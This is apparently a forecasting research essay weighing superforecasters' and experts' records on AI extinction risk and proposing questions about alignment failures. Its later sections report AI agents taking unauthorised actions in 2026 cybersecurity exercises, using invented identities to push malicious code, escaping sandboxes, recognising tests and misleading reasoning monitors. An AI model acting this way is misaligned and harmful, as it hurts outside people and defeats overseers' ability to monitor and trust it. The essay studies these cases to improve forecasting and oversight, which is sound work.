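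An observer could still include the superforecasters' general record in the starting odds. Starting at 4 to 1 in their favour would give a blended estimate of 0.9 percent. If the four AI results counted as one fully relevant surprise, trust in the superforecasters would fall from 80 to 59 percent, still higher than trust in the experts, and the estimate would rise to 1.5 percent. It would be inconsistent to count the superforecasters' successes on geopolitics but ignore their errors on AI, which is closer to the question.

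### Could neither record be relevant?

The remaining position is that extinction differs so much from anything forecasters have been scored on that neither record can be used to judge who is right. Nobody has shown that accuracy on early-resolving questions carries over to forecasts seventy years out or to unprecedented events, and the near-zero correlations in the XPT give this view some support.

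It is hard to defend treating the benchmark results as completely irrelevant, though. An extinction estimate depends partly on what AI will be able to do and when, and people who repeatedly get that wrong have a worse basis for the rest of their argument. Forecasting skill also seems to transfer somewhat between ordinary subjects. The results are more plausibly weak evidence, which means a power somewhat above 0. With one surprise, any power up to 0.5 gives a blended estimate between 1.7 and 2.0 percent.

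If neither track record is relevant, there is also no evidence for trusting the two groups equally, and the 1.7 percent results from an arbitrary choice of starting odds. That choice affects the estimate more than the relevance of the benchmarks does. With a power of 0.3, an observer who starts at 4 to 1 for the superforecasters ends at 1.0 percent, and one who starts at 4 to 1 for the experts ends at 2.6 percent. To justify either starting point without track records, the observer would have to judge the arguments about AI directly.

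## Do capability questions test how dangerous AI is, or only how soon it arrives?

Benchmark forecasts are about what AI can do. An extinction estimate also depends on whether people can control AI and how bad a failure could get. A forecaster can be wrong about capabilities and right about the rest, so it helps to split the estimate into stages and check which stages a question tests.

### Three stages of an extinction estimate

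For AI to cause human extinction by 2100, someone has to build very capable AI in time, its aims or its use have to go badly wrong, and the failure has to kill everyone. The probability of extinction is the product of three probabilities, each assuming that the earlier stages have happened:

P(extinction) = P(capable AI) × P(failure | capable AI) × P(everyone dies | failure)

A question about a mathematics score or the length of a software task tests only the first stage. A question about whether developers will have to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power mainly tests the second stage. A question about whether AI will kill a million people without an effective response also concerns the third. When McCaslin and colleagues sorted questions by topic, 48 percent of those from forecasting platforms concerned the acceleration of AI and only 7 percent concerned harms. Of the questions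 from their interviews, 36 percent concerned acceleration and 20 percent concerned harms.

The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration ended with an estimate of 0.12 percent. Suppose this sceptic gives capable AI a 50 percent chance by 2100. The last two stages must then have a combined probability of 0.24 percent, because 0.5 × 0.24% = 0.12%. If the sceptic becomes certain of capable AI after seeing benchmark results, the estimate rises to 0.24 percent. The median concerned participant's estimate of 20 percent is still 83 times as high.

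More generally, becoming certain of the first stage can multiply an estimate by at most 1/p, where p is the probability the forecaster already gave it. To raise an estimate from 0.12 to 20 percent this way, a sceptic would have to start with a p of 0.6 percent. The real sceptics already gave such AI about a 90 percent chance by 2100, so certainty would raise their estimate only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent.

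In the XPT, AI experts gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and superforecasters gave 2.13 percent, a factor of 5.6. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives the implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction, which is 25 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters, a factor of only 1.4. The two factors multiply to the eightfold gap in extinction estimates, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen. (These are ratios of medians, so they are approximate.) But the factor of 5.6 could come from superforecasters expecting AI later, thinking it less dangerous, or both.

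### Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do

Cotra's model uses the price of computing and spending on training runs, among other inputs, to predict the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the XPT's superforecasters in 2022 expected transformative AI later than the model predicted, even when the model used their own forecasts of prices and spending.

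LEAP's superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than its experts. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as human labour. Both groups gave a median 80 percent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

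These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that the panel does not agree this century. The experts also gave a 25 percent chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, again assuming it comes before 2100. Together these figures imply that the experts would give AGI an even chance overall of arriving by the late 2050s. The three-year difference between the groups is small compared with that uncertainty.

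If the XPT's superforecasters gave low risk estimates mainly because they expected AI later, LEAP's superforecasters should now be about as worried as its experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophe a few weeks later, in Wave 9, but its post on the results reported only the experts' medians, so the post doesn't show whether the gap in risk estimates closed along with the gap in timelines.

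The closest available comparison is a question about much smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. Superforecasters are evidently willing to predict serious harm from AI. But superforecasters and experts mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. A catastrophe would require about 800 million deaths, so a forecaster could expect one of these smaller disasters and still think a catastrophe nearly impossible.

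Even if the missing figures showed that superforecasters and experts now agree, the wider dispute would remain. LEAP's experts are much less worried than the concerned group in the earlier studies, so superforecasters could agree with them and still disagree widely with that group.

### Does faster progress make AI more dangerous?

The calculation for the sceptic assumed that capable AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. LEAP's experts apparently disagree. In the Wave 9 survey, panellists estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10 percent of humanity, not extinction. They gave separate estimates for LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios for progress up to 2030. *Introducing LEAP* illustrates the rapid scenario with examples such as AI writing prize-worthy novels and finishing years of research in days or weeks.

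| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Between 2050 and 2100, the risk grows by five percentage points in the rapid scenario and by one in the slow scenario. If rapid progress only brought the same danger forward, the risk in the slow scenario should catch up later in the century rather than fall further behind.

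The experts' answers make more sense if speed itself adds danger than if a slow start merely makes capable AI less likely to arrive by 2100. If capable AI were equally dangerous whenever it came, the fivefold difference would require its chance of arriving by 2100 to be only 20 percent after a slow start, which is hard to reconcile with the same panel's overall figure of 80 percent. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Safety researchers would also have less time to find the flaws in one generation of AI before companies released the next.

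On these numbers, a question about the pace of AI progress is highly informative. Suppose someone who shares the experts' estimates gives the rapid scenario a 25 percent chance and the slow one 75 percent. Their overall estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 is then 4 percent, and learning which scenario came true would remove about 8 percent of their uncertainty. In the conditional trees study, where the ultimate question was extinction, the superforecasters' best question removed an average of 6 percent. A single benchmark result would remove much less, because it gives only partial information about the overall pace.

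A sceptic who relied on slow progress could therefore have to revise their estimate more than the first example suggests. Suppose the 0.12 percent combines two possibilities: a 10 percent chance that capable AI arrives by 2035, with a 0.6 percent risk of extinction if it does, and a 40 percent chance that it arrives later, with a 0.15 percent risk. If it arrives by 2035, the sceptic's estimate rises fivefold, to 0.6 percent, but the 20 percent estimate is still 33 times as high.

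The change could be far larger for someone who thought capable AI very unlikely this century. A forecaster who gave it a 4 percent chance could raise an extinction estimate up to 25-fold on learning that it would arrive. An estimate that started at the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent would then rise to as much as 9.5 percent, above the AI experts' 3 percent. The superforecasters' timelines were long in 2022, so news about capabilities could reasonably have changed some of their estimates a great deal. LEAP's superforecasters already give AGI an 80 percent chance by 2100, so learning that it was certain to arrive would multiply their estimates by only 1.25, unless it also came much sooner than they expected.

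### Expecting AI soon without expecting disaster

Timelines and danger can also point in opposite directions. The two forecasters in this table are invented.

| | Expects AI late, if at all | Expects AI soon |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI by 2100 | 30% | 95% |
| Failure, if capable AI arrives | 60% | 10% |
| Everyone dies, if there is a failure | 50% | 1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 9% | 0.1% |

An observer who trusts the two forecasters equally starts with an average extinction estimate of about 4.5 percent. If capable AI then arrives, the observer's trust in the forecaster who gave it a 30 percent chance falls from 50 to 24 percent, because the other forecaster gave it 95 percent. If the observer changes nothing else, the average, now weighted by trust, falls to 2.2 percent.

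But the arrival of capable AI is also event evidence. The forecaster who doubted that it would come thinks it extremely dangerous, and would now put extinction at 30 percent. With both changes, the blended estimate is

0.24 × 30% + 0.76 × 0.1% = 7.3%

So the observer should become more worried even though the less worried forecaster made the better prediction.

Capability might also make AI easier to align. A system that understands its instructions better should make fewer harmful mistakes, and AI that can prove theorems and write software could help with safety research. If so, a high benchmark score would be a reason to think failure less likely. One reply is that a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Another is that AI will also speed up capability research, so safety work might make no progress relative to it.

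The outcome depends partly on which kinds of research AI does well. In November 2026, METR reported a new round of tests that added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

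Alignment research probably needs a lot of this kind of judgement, since no automatic test can show that a system has the aims its developers intended. Fast progress on benchmarks may therefore not bring equally fast progress on safety. But the same weakness should slow AI's contribution to capability research, because choosing which experiments to run takes judgement too.

### Do benchmark scores show what AI can do at work?

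Benchmarks don't fully test even the first stage. Their designers need tasks that a computer can mark, and AI companies can train models on the same kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. Even RE-Bench, which METR designed to resemble AI research, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback. Epoch AI contrasts these problems with real projects, which can involve millions of lines of code.

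Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by factors of 111 and 114. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

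The OpenAI data come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
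| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These rates suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the 80 percent standard. In October, the odds of success were 46 to 54, or 0.85, on the shorter tasks and 35 to 65, or 0.54, on tasks about twice as long. Doubling the length therefore multiplied the odds by about 0.63. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 80 to 20, or 4. If the pattern also holds for shorter tasks, and we take 2.8 hours as the middle of the first band, reaching those odds requires halving the length about 3.4 times, to 16 minutes. The same calculation gives these horizons for both months.

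| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. But while the 80 percent horizon barely moved, the 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. That is only a little slower than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. Naam's further conclusion, that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecast, looks much weaker at the 50 percent standard. Both rows extrapolate from only two points, and the 80 percent row extrapolates a long way.

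In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks affect the results most when the required success rate is high. If a tenth of the assignments at OpenAI could not be done as described, the 80 percent horizon for the remaining ones would be 26 minutes instead of 16. If more than a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 80 percent overall.

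Another objection is that the 26.7 hours was converted into METR's units from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, rather than measured directly. METR's units are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that plausible errors in the human completion times moved the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A 2.3-fold error would explain only a small part of the 33-fold gap.

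The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of work at OpenAI, a modest improvement could lift agents from 12 minutes to half an hour, and a large ratio between two horizons may exaggerate the difference in ability.

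METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most of its tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its completion times are also for someone new to a project. If the times at OpenAI are for experienced staff, the same task would count as longer on METR's scale. Naam's results are therefore compatible with METR's chart, and are better evidence against reading the chart as a forecast of AI's ability to do any job.

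Naam has little data on Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two companies. The main evidence about Anthropic is METR's finding that progress doubled in speed, which Cotra (2026) discussed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* two weeks before Naam's post. Cotra calculates that doubling the speed of overall progress would require AI to make researchers four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times as fast now that the easier discoveries have been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But METR measured the doubling with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the finding is open to the same doubts as other benchmark results. The public report redacts most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so staff impressions are the main sign outsiders have of a change in practical work.

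METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides firmer evidence from a small experiment. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Naam's measure leaves out this practical benefit, since an agent that often fails by itself can still save its user a lot of time. However, a program's running time is easy to check, so the pilot doesn't show that AI helps as much with work that requires judgement.

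*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports Naam's view on ordinary office work. It tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index. AI companies' revenue is evidence against Naam's view. It grew faster than even the worried forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected, and Epoch AI suggests that AI may be becoming useful faster than people with either short or long timelines had predicted.

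A forecaster who underestimated benchmark scores may therefore have been less wrong about practical ability. Questions about real work would test the first stage more directly. An organiser could ask, for example, when agents at OpenAI will complete 80 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If the log odds of success keep rising as they did between March and October 2026, that will happen around August 2027. Forecasters who share Naam's doubts would presumably choose a later date.

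## Which questions about alignment failures and AI incidents could separate the camps?

Questions about how well AI does real work are tests of each camp's forecast for when capable AI will arrive. The camps disagree more about what that AI will do once it arrives, and questions about alignment failures and AI incidents test that more directly.

A question about alignment failures or AI incidents must meet three conditions to separate the camps. The camps must give it clearly different probabilities, or the outcome can't favour either. The answer must be public and unambiguous. Both camps must agree beforehand what each answer would mean. Otherwise a concerned forecaster can take an incident as a sign of danger, while a sceptic takes its detection as a sign that safeguards work.

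Public forecasting platforms have few questions that could help. McCaslin and colleagues collected 47 questions about alignment from these platforms, and only two concerned AI that seeks power or deceives people. The interviews in the conditional trees study produced more promising questions.

### Four questions from the conditional trees study

Eight sceptical superforecasters and five concerned experts rated each question in this table. "Risk if yes" is the average factor by which they would multiply their estimated probability of extinction if the answer were yes. The rating is the share of their own uncertainty about extinction that they expected the answer to remove.

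| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Risk if yes | Rating | Experts: chance | Risk if yes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system behaves deceptively (by 2030) | 32% | × 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | × 1.1 | 0.85% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI system that seeks power (by 2050) | 38% | × 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | × 1.4 | 3.00% |
| AI restricts many people's rights (by 2030) | 16% | × 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | × 1.9 | 1.26% |
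| AI investment is high and safety indicators are weak (by 2070) | 38% | × 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | × 4.2 | 10.19% |

The question about deceptive AI would give useful track-record evidence whichever way it resolved. A yes would favour the experts by about two to one, and a no would favour the superforecasters by the same amount. It resolves yes if any one of these things happens by 2030:

- A system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers did not intend, and an inquiry by the company, a government or a regulator reports that it deceived, or may have deceived, its developers or deployers.
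- A system from one of those labs does at least $10,000 of unintended damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plan from people or misleading them about it.
- A top lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, or something equivalent.

The expert who suggested this question was thinking of a deployed system that did something bad, and a later analysis showing that it wasn't a mistake. The final wording doesn't require deployment or harm, and a lab's public report of deception is enough. A company could therefore resolve the question by publishing a case of deception it found in a routine safety test.

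The power-seeking question resolves yes only if developers try to disable or destroy one of their own systems, by choice or on a regulator's order. The system must have cost at least $5 million and must first have done at least one thing on a list that includes hacking, manipulating people, taking over a bank account, acquiring large amounts of computing power and resisting attempts to restrain it. The cost threshold excludes very little, since McCaslin and colleagues cite an estimate of $35 million for training a game-playing system in 2017. The unclear meaning of "disable" is a harder problem. If it covers stopping a single session, the event is commonplace, but if it means permanently retiring the model, a company could respond to a serious failure by retraining the model instead, and the question would not resolve yes.

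The question about rights covers five kinds of restriction by AI systems, including preventing at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election, cutting more than 10 percent of a country's people off from all or part of the internet for three months, and keeping at least 1 percent of a country's people from much of their money for a year. Banks already come close to the last threshold. UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over suspected financial crime in 2019–20, about 1.2 for every 100 residents, although probably not all for a year. If banks handed these decisions to software, the question might resolve yes without any AI system acting against its owner's wishes. A government that used AI to censor the internet could also meet the criteria, but the camps disagree much less about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself.

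One person's extreme answer accounts for most of the superforecasters' high rating for that question. On average, the other seven would not have changed their estimates of extinction.

The question about investment reverses the usual pattern, because the superforecasters thought the alarming outcome twice as likely as the experts did. It applies to the three years after total spending on computing for AI passes $1 trillion, so it could resolve decades before 2070. Two conditions must hold:

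- Most of a panel of experts strongly agree that alignment looks difficult and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous. The 2022 leaders of Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, nominate the panel.
- Congress never mentions AI safety in a session about as often as it mentioned Covid in 2021.

The choice of panel may explain why the sceptics gave the higher probability, since they could expect worried people to nominate other worried people. The comparison with Covid is also so demanding that AI safety could become a major political issue and still count as neglected. If the question resolves yes, the sceptics will have made the better forecast, but the experts will raise their estimates of extinction about fourfold.

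### Why harm alone may not separate the camps

A question about deaths or financial losses avoids arguments about what counts as deception. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported that in LEAP's Wave 9, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance, and experts 62 percent, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Such an event would favour the superforecasters by only 1.13 to 1, and if none occurred by then, the result would favour the experts by 1.27 to 1.

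An early answer would not help separate the camps either. If the event happens, both groups expect a 50 percent chance of it by 2035 and a 25 percent chance by 2031. Combining the medians gives an overall chance by 2031 of about 18 percent for superforecasters and 16 percent for experts.

LEAP's experts are less worried than the concerned camp, whose members might have given a higher figure. Even so, the event would be little evidence of the danger they have in mind. A faulty system could kill 50 people by shutting down a power grid without pursuing any aim of its own, and a sceptic could confidently predict such an event.

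Financial losses from cybercrime have a similar weakness, because they will mostly reflect what criminals do with AI. The FBI publishes a figure every year, so forecasts can be checked early. It reported nearly $21 billion for 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

A question about AI harm bears more on the dispute if it specifies the cause. One question in the conditional trees study would resolve yes only if AI killed more than a million people within a year, no human in control intended it, and the world's response left the risk almost as high as before. The superforecasters gave this a 6 percent chance by 2050 and would, on average, have multiplied their extinction estimates by 23 if it happened. But the question can't serve as an early warning, because more than a million people would have to die before it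 resolved yes.

### Biological risk: a test passed and a trial failed

Some questions about dangerous capabilities have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

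In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to reach that level after 2030. When the researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Experts and superforecasters made the same mistake, so the result gave little reason to prefer either group.

A later experiment measured practical help instead of test answers. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast the share of novices who would finish all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 2026).

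| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest to the trial's result, but they also expected AI to help, and the trial found no significant effect. Their advantage over the experts was not statistically significant either (p = 0.24 for the group with AI), in a sample of 30 superforecasters and 47 experts. Superforecasters had been slower than experts to expect progress on benchmarks. If the trial is typical, that caution makes them more accurate about what people can do with AI in practice.

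The trial also came close to meeting the third condition, because the researchers asked in advance how the results would change risk estimates. In a follow-up survey, respondents put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 5 percent both with and without AI, and at 0.7 percent if AI increased the rate to 25 percent. The actual result moved their median from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

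The two studies also provide a rough check on conditional forecasts. AI had passed the virology test before Parry and colleagues began their survey, so the earlier experts' forecasts implied an annual risk of about 1.5 percent. The new respondents' initial estimate was 0.3 percent, even though their definition of an outbreak was broader. The samples differed, and some of the new respondents may not have known about the test result. But the comparison suggests that people reacted much less to AI passing the test than the first group had said they would.

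### OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest's respondents gave chances of 60, 65 and 30 percent that OpenAI would raise three of the danger ratings it gives its own models, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent each time.

A fourth question never resolved. Respondents gave a 40 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion from medium to high, but the company removed that category from its framework in April 2025. If a question relies on a company's own categories, the company can cancel the question by changing them, even unintentionally.

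The ratings are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's "high" level for biological and similar dangers requires that a model be able to help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help someone with only basic training create a known one. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 has reached the second standard. A concerned forecaster might see a "high" rating as evidence of danger, but a sceptic could see it as caution by a company that would rather overrate a risk than miss one. The result of Active Site's trial partly supports the sceptic, although the trial tested models older than GPT-5.2.

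### Would the July 2026 incident count?

The closest match to the alignment questions so far is an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

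AISI's report alone doesn't clearly resolve the question about deceptive AI. AISI is a government body and its investigation found signs of deception, but the criterion about inquiries refers to deceiving developers or deployers, and the agent mainly deceived outsiders. The damage criterion isn't met. The remaining criterion requires a top lab to report the deception, and AISI is not a lab. A public statement from Anthropic that its model had behaved deceptively would be enough.

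Based on the groups' averages, a yes would raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from 0.25 to about 0.8 percent and the experts' from 16.8 to about 18.5 percent. The 0.8 percent figure is doubtful because the average increase probably reflects a few strong reactions. Across all the study's 2030 questions, the middle half of the superforecasters' answers ranged from no change to a 50 percent rise.

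The power-seeking question remains open. Its list includes hacking and manipulating people, but the question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system. AISI stopped the runs and restricted its own staff's access to the models. The incident doesn't meet the criteria on rights or investment.

A concerned reader can point out that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI says the deception arose because the agent kept looking for ways to complete its task, and that this kind of behaviour had until recently been largely theoretical. A sceptic can reply that AISI had asked for a cyberattack, turned off the developers' safety filters and left the internet connection open. In some runs, mistaken instructions also led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution, though AISI notes that the behaviour also occurred in runs without that mistake. Both camps can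 say the failure fits their view, because nobody asked them beforehand how they would interpret a failure under these conditions.

### First explanations can change

Four other incidents in 2026 show the danger of resolving a question too quickly. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed.

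On 30 July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they thought their targets were simulated. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. A judge resolving a question about alignment failure might have answered no at the end of July and yes a few weeks later.

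Even the revised account doesn't clearly establish deception. Anthropic says the models never tried to hide evidence of their actions and had no goals beyond the assigned task. Its analysis of Mythos 5's internal workings found only weak evidence that what the model said differed from its internal state.

Luck affects these cases too. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. A question about how often something happens over many runs is therefore more informative than one that depends on a single run.

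### Better behaviour, or better detection of tests?

Anthropic publishes rates of this kind. After these incidents, it built simulations in which a model could finish its task only by going beyond the permitted targets, or by probing or escaping its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5 was the most likely of the tested models to do this. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

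None of the four questions is about rates, so these results would not resolve any of them. The results are still relevant to the dispute, because McCaslin and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI risk tended to see alignment as an ordinary technical problem that engineers would solve when they needed to. Such sceptics would expect the fall from 80 to 30 percent in newer models.

The concerned camp can reply that newer models may simply have become better at recognizing tests. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do in a real one.

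If a model nearly always suspects it is being tested, its results are little evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. Suppose a model voiced suspicion in 960 of 1,000 trials. Even if it committed no violations in the other 40, its true violation rate when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as 7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Some evidence suggests that believing in a simulation doesn't fully explain the bad behaviour. When Anthropic edited the record of its worst incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when it had unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet. These results make the older model look worse, but they don't show whether the newer models' improvement would carry over to real use.

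### What outsiders can't see

Most of the evidence about alignment failures is in records that only developers hold. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, but that search missed the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Outsiders could not have run these searches, although Anthropic has since given METR wide access to investigate.

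Automated monitoring can also fail. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

Underreporting weakens the evidence from the absence of a report more than the evidence from a report. Suppose the experts' 66 percent and the superforecasters' 32 percent are their probabilities that a deceptive incident happens, and both groups think a developer would disclose it half the time. Their probabilities of a public report are then 33 and 16 percent. A report still favours the experts by about two to one, but the absence of one favours the superforecasters by only 84 to 67, or 1.25 to 1, compared with two to one under full disclosure. If developers disclose few incidents, years without a report would barely support the superforecasters, even if they are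 right.

### When a warning leads to protection

An incident can reveal a danger and also prompt changes that reduce it. After July, AISI tightened its control of internet access and began adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. LEAP's panellists disagreed about whether such warnings would lead to protective rules before AI could cause a catastrophe.

In the 2025 study of biological risk, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus. With strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent, close to the 0.3 percent baseline. A question about the capability alone would miss most of that reduction.

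Questions about government responses need careful wording too. In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, so someone who had predicted a government crackdown was right in substance but got no credit for it.

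### Three questions that avoid these faults

The first proposed question is about real use, and it leaves the decision to investigators whom both camps trust:

> By the end of 2028, will an investigator both camps named in advance report that an AI system in ordinary use took a serious action its user and operator had not authorised, and hid it from them?

Ordinary use would include work by a developer's own staff, but not safety tests, training or any task in which someone told the system to attack or deceive. Serious actions would include breaking into an outside computer, moving money, copying itself to another machine and disabling its monitoring. The investigator would judge the system's conduct from complete records, without relying on what the system said it believed. If no named investigator had access to such records from at least two leading developers, the question would be void,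 so that a lack of reported incidents could not count as evidence of safety. None of the test incidents described above would qualify.

Another question would check whether good behaviour in tests carries over:

> Will the leading AI model of January 2028 take unauthorised actions more than three times as often in its first six months of public use as it did on matched tasks before release?

Both sides would first agree on how to identify the leading model. Independent reviewers would then compare real sessions with tests that used the same kinds of task and the same permissions, without knowing which were which. Concerned forecasters who think models hide bad behaviour during tests should give a higher probability to finding more unauthorised actions in real sessions than in tests, compared with sceptics who think the tests work. The samples would have to be large. If a model took an unauthorised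 action once in 10,000 sessions, a million sessions would contain about 100 cases, enough to tell that rate from one three times as high. Reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the sessions that the automated search had not flagged, and developers would have to protect customers' privacy.

A follow-up to the first question would separate the warning from the response:

> If an investigator reports such an incident, will the developer or a government withdraw the system or restrict its use for at least 30 days, starting within three months of the report?

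Restrictions on models already released would count. Before the questions resolved, each forecaster would estimate extinction risk for three cases: no incident, an incident followed by restrictions, and an incident without them. Forecasters would have to put their expectations into numbers, whether they were sceptics who expected developers to fix the problem or concerned forecasters who expected them to carry on.

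Organisers should first try all three questions on a few people from each camp, to check that the camps' probabilities differ. If the concerned group gave the first question a 40 percent chance and the sceptics gave it 10 percent, a yes would favour the concerned group by four to one and a no would favour the sceptics by 1.5 to 1.
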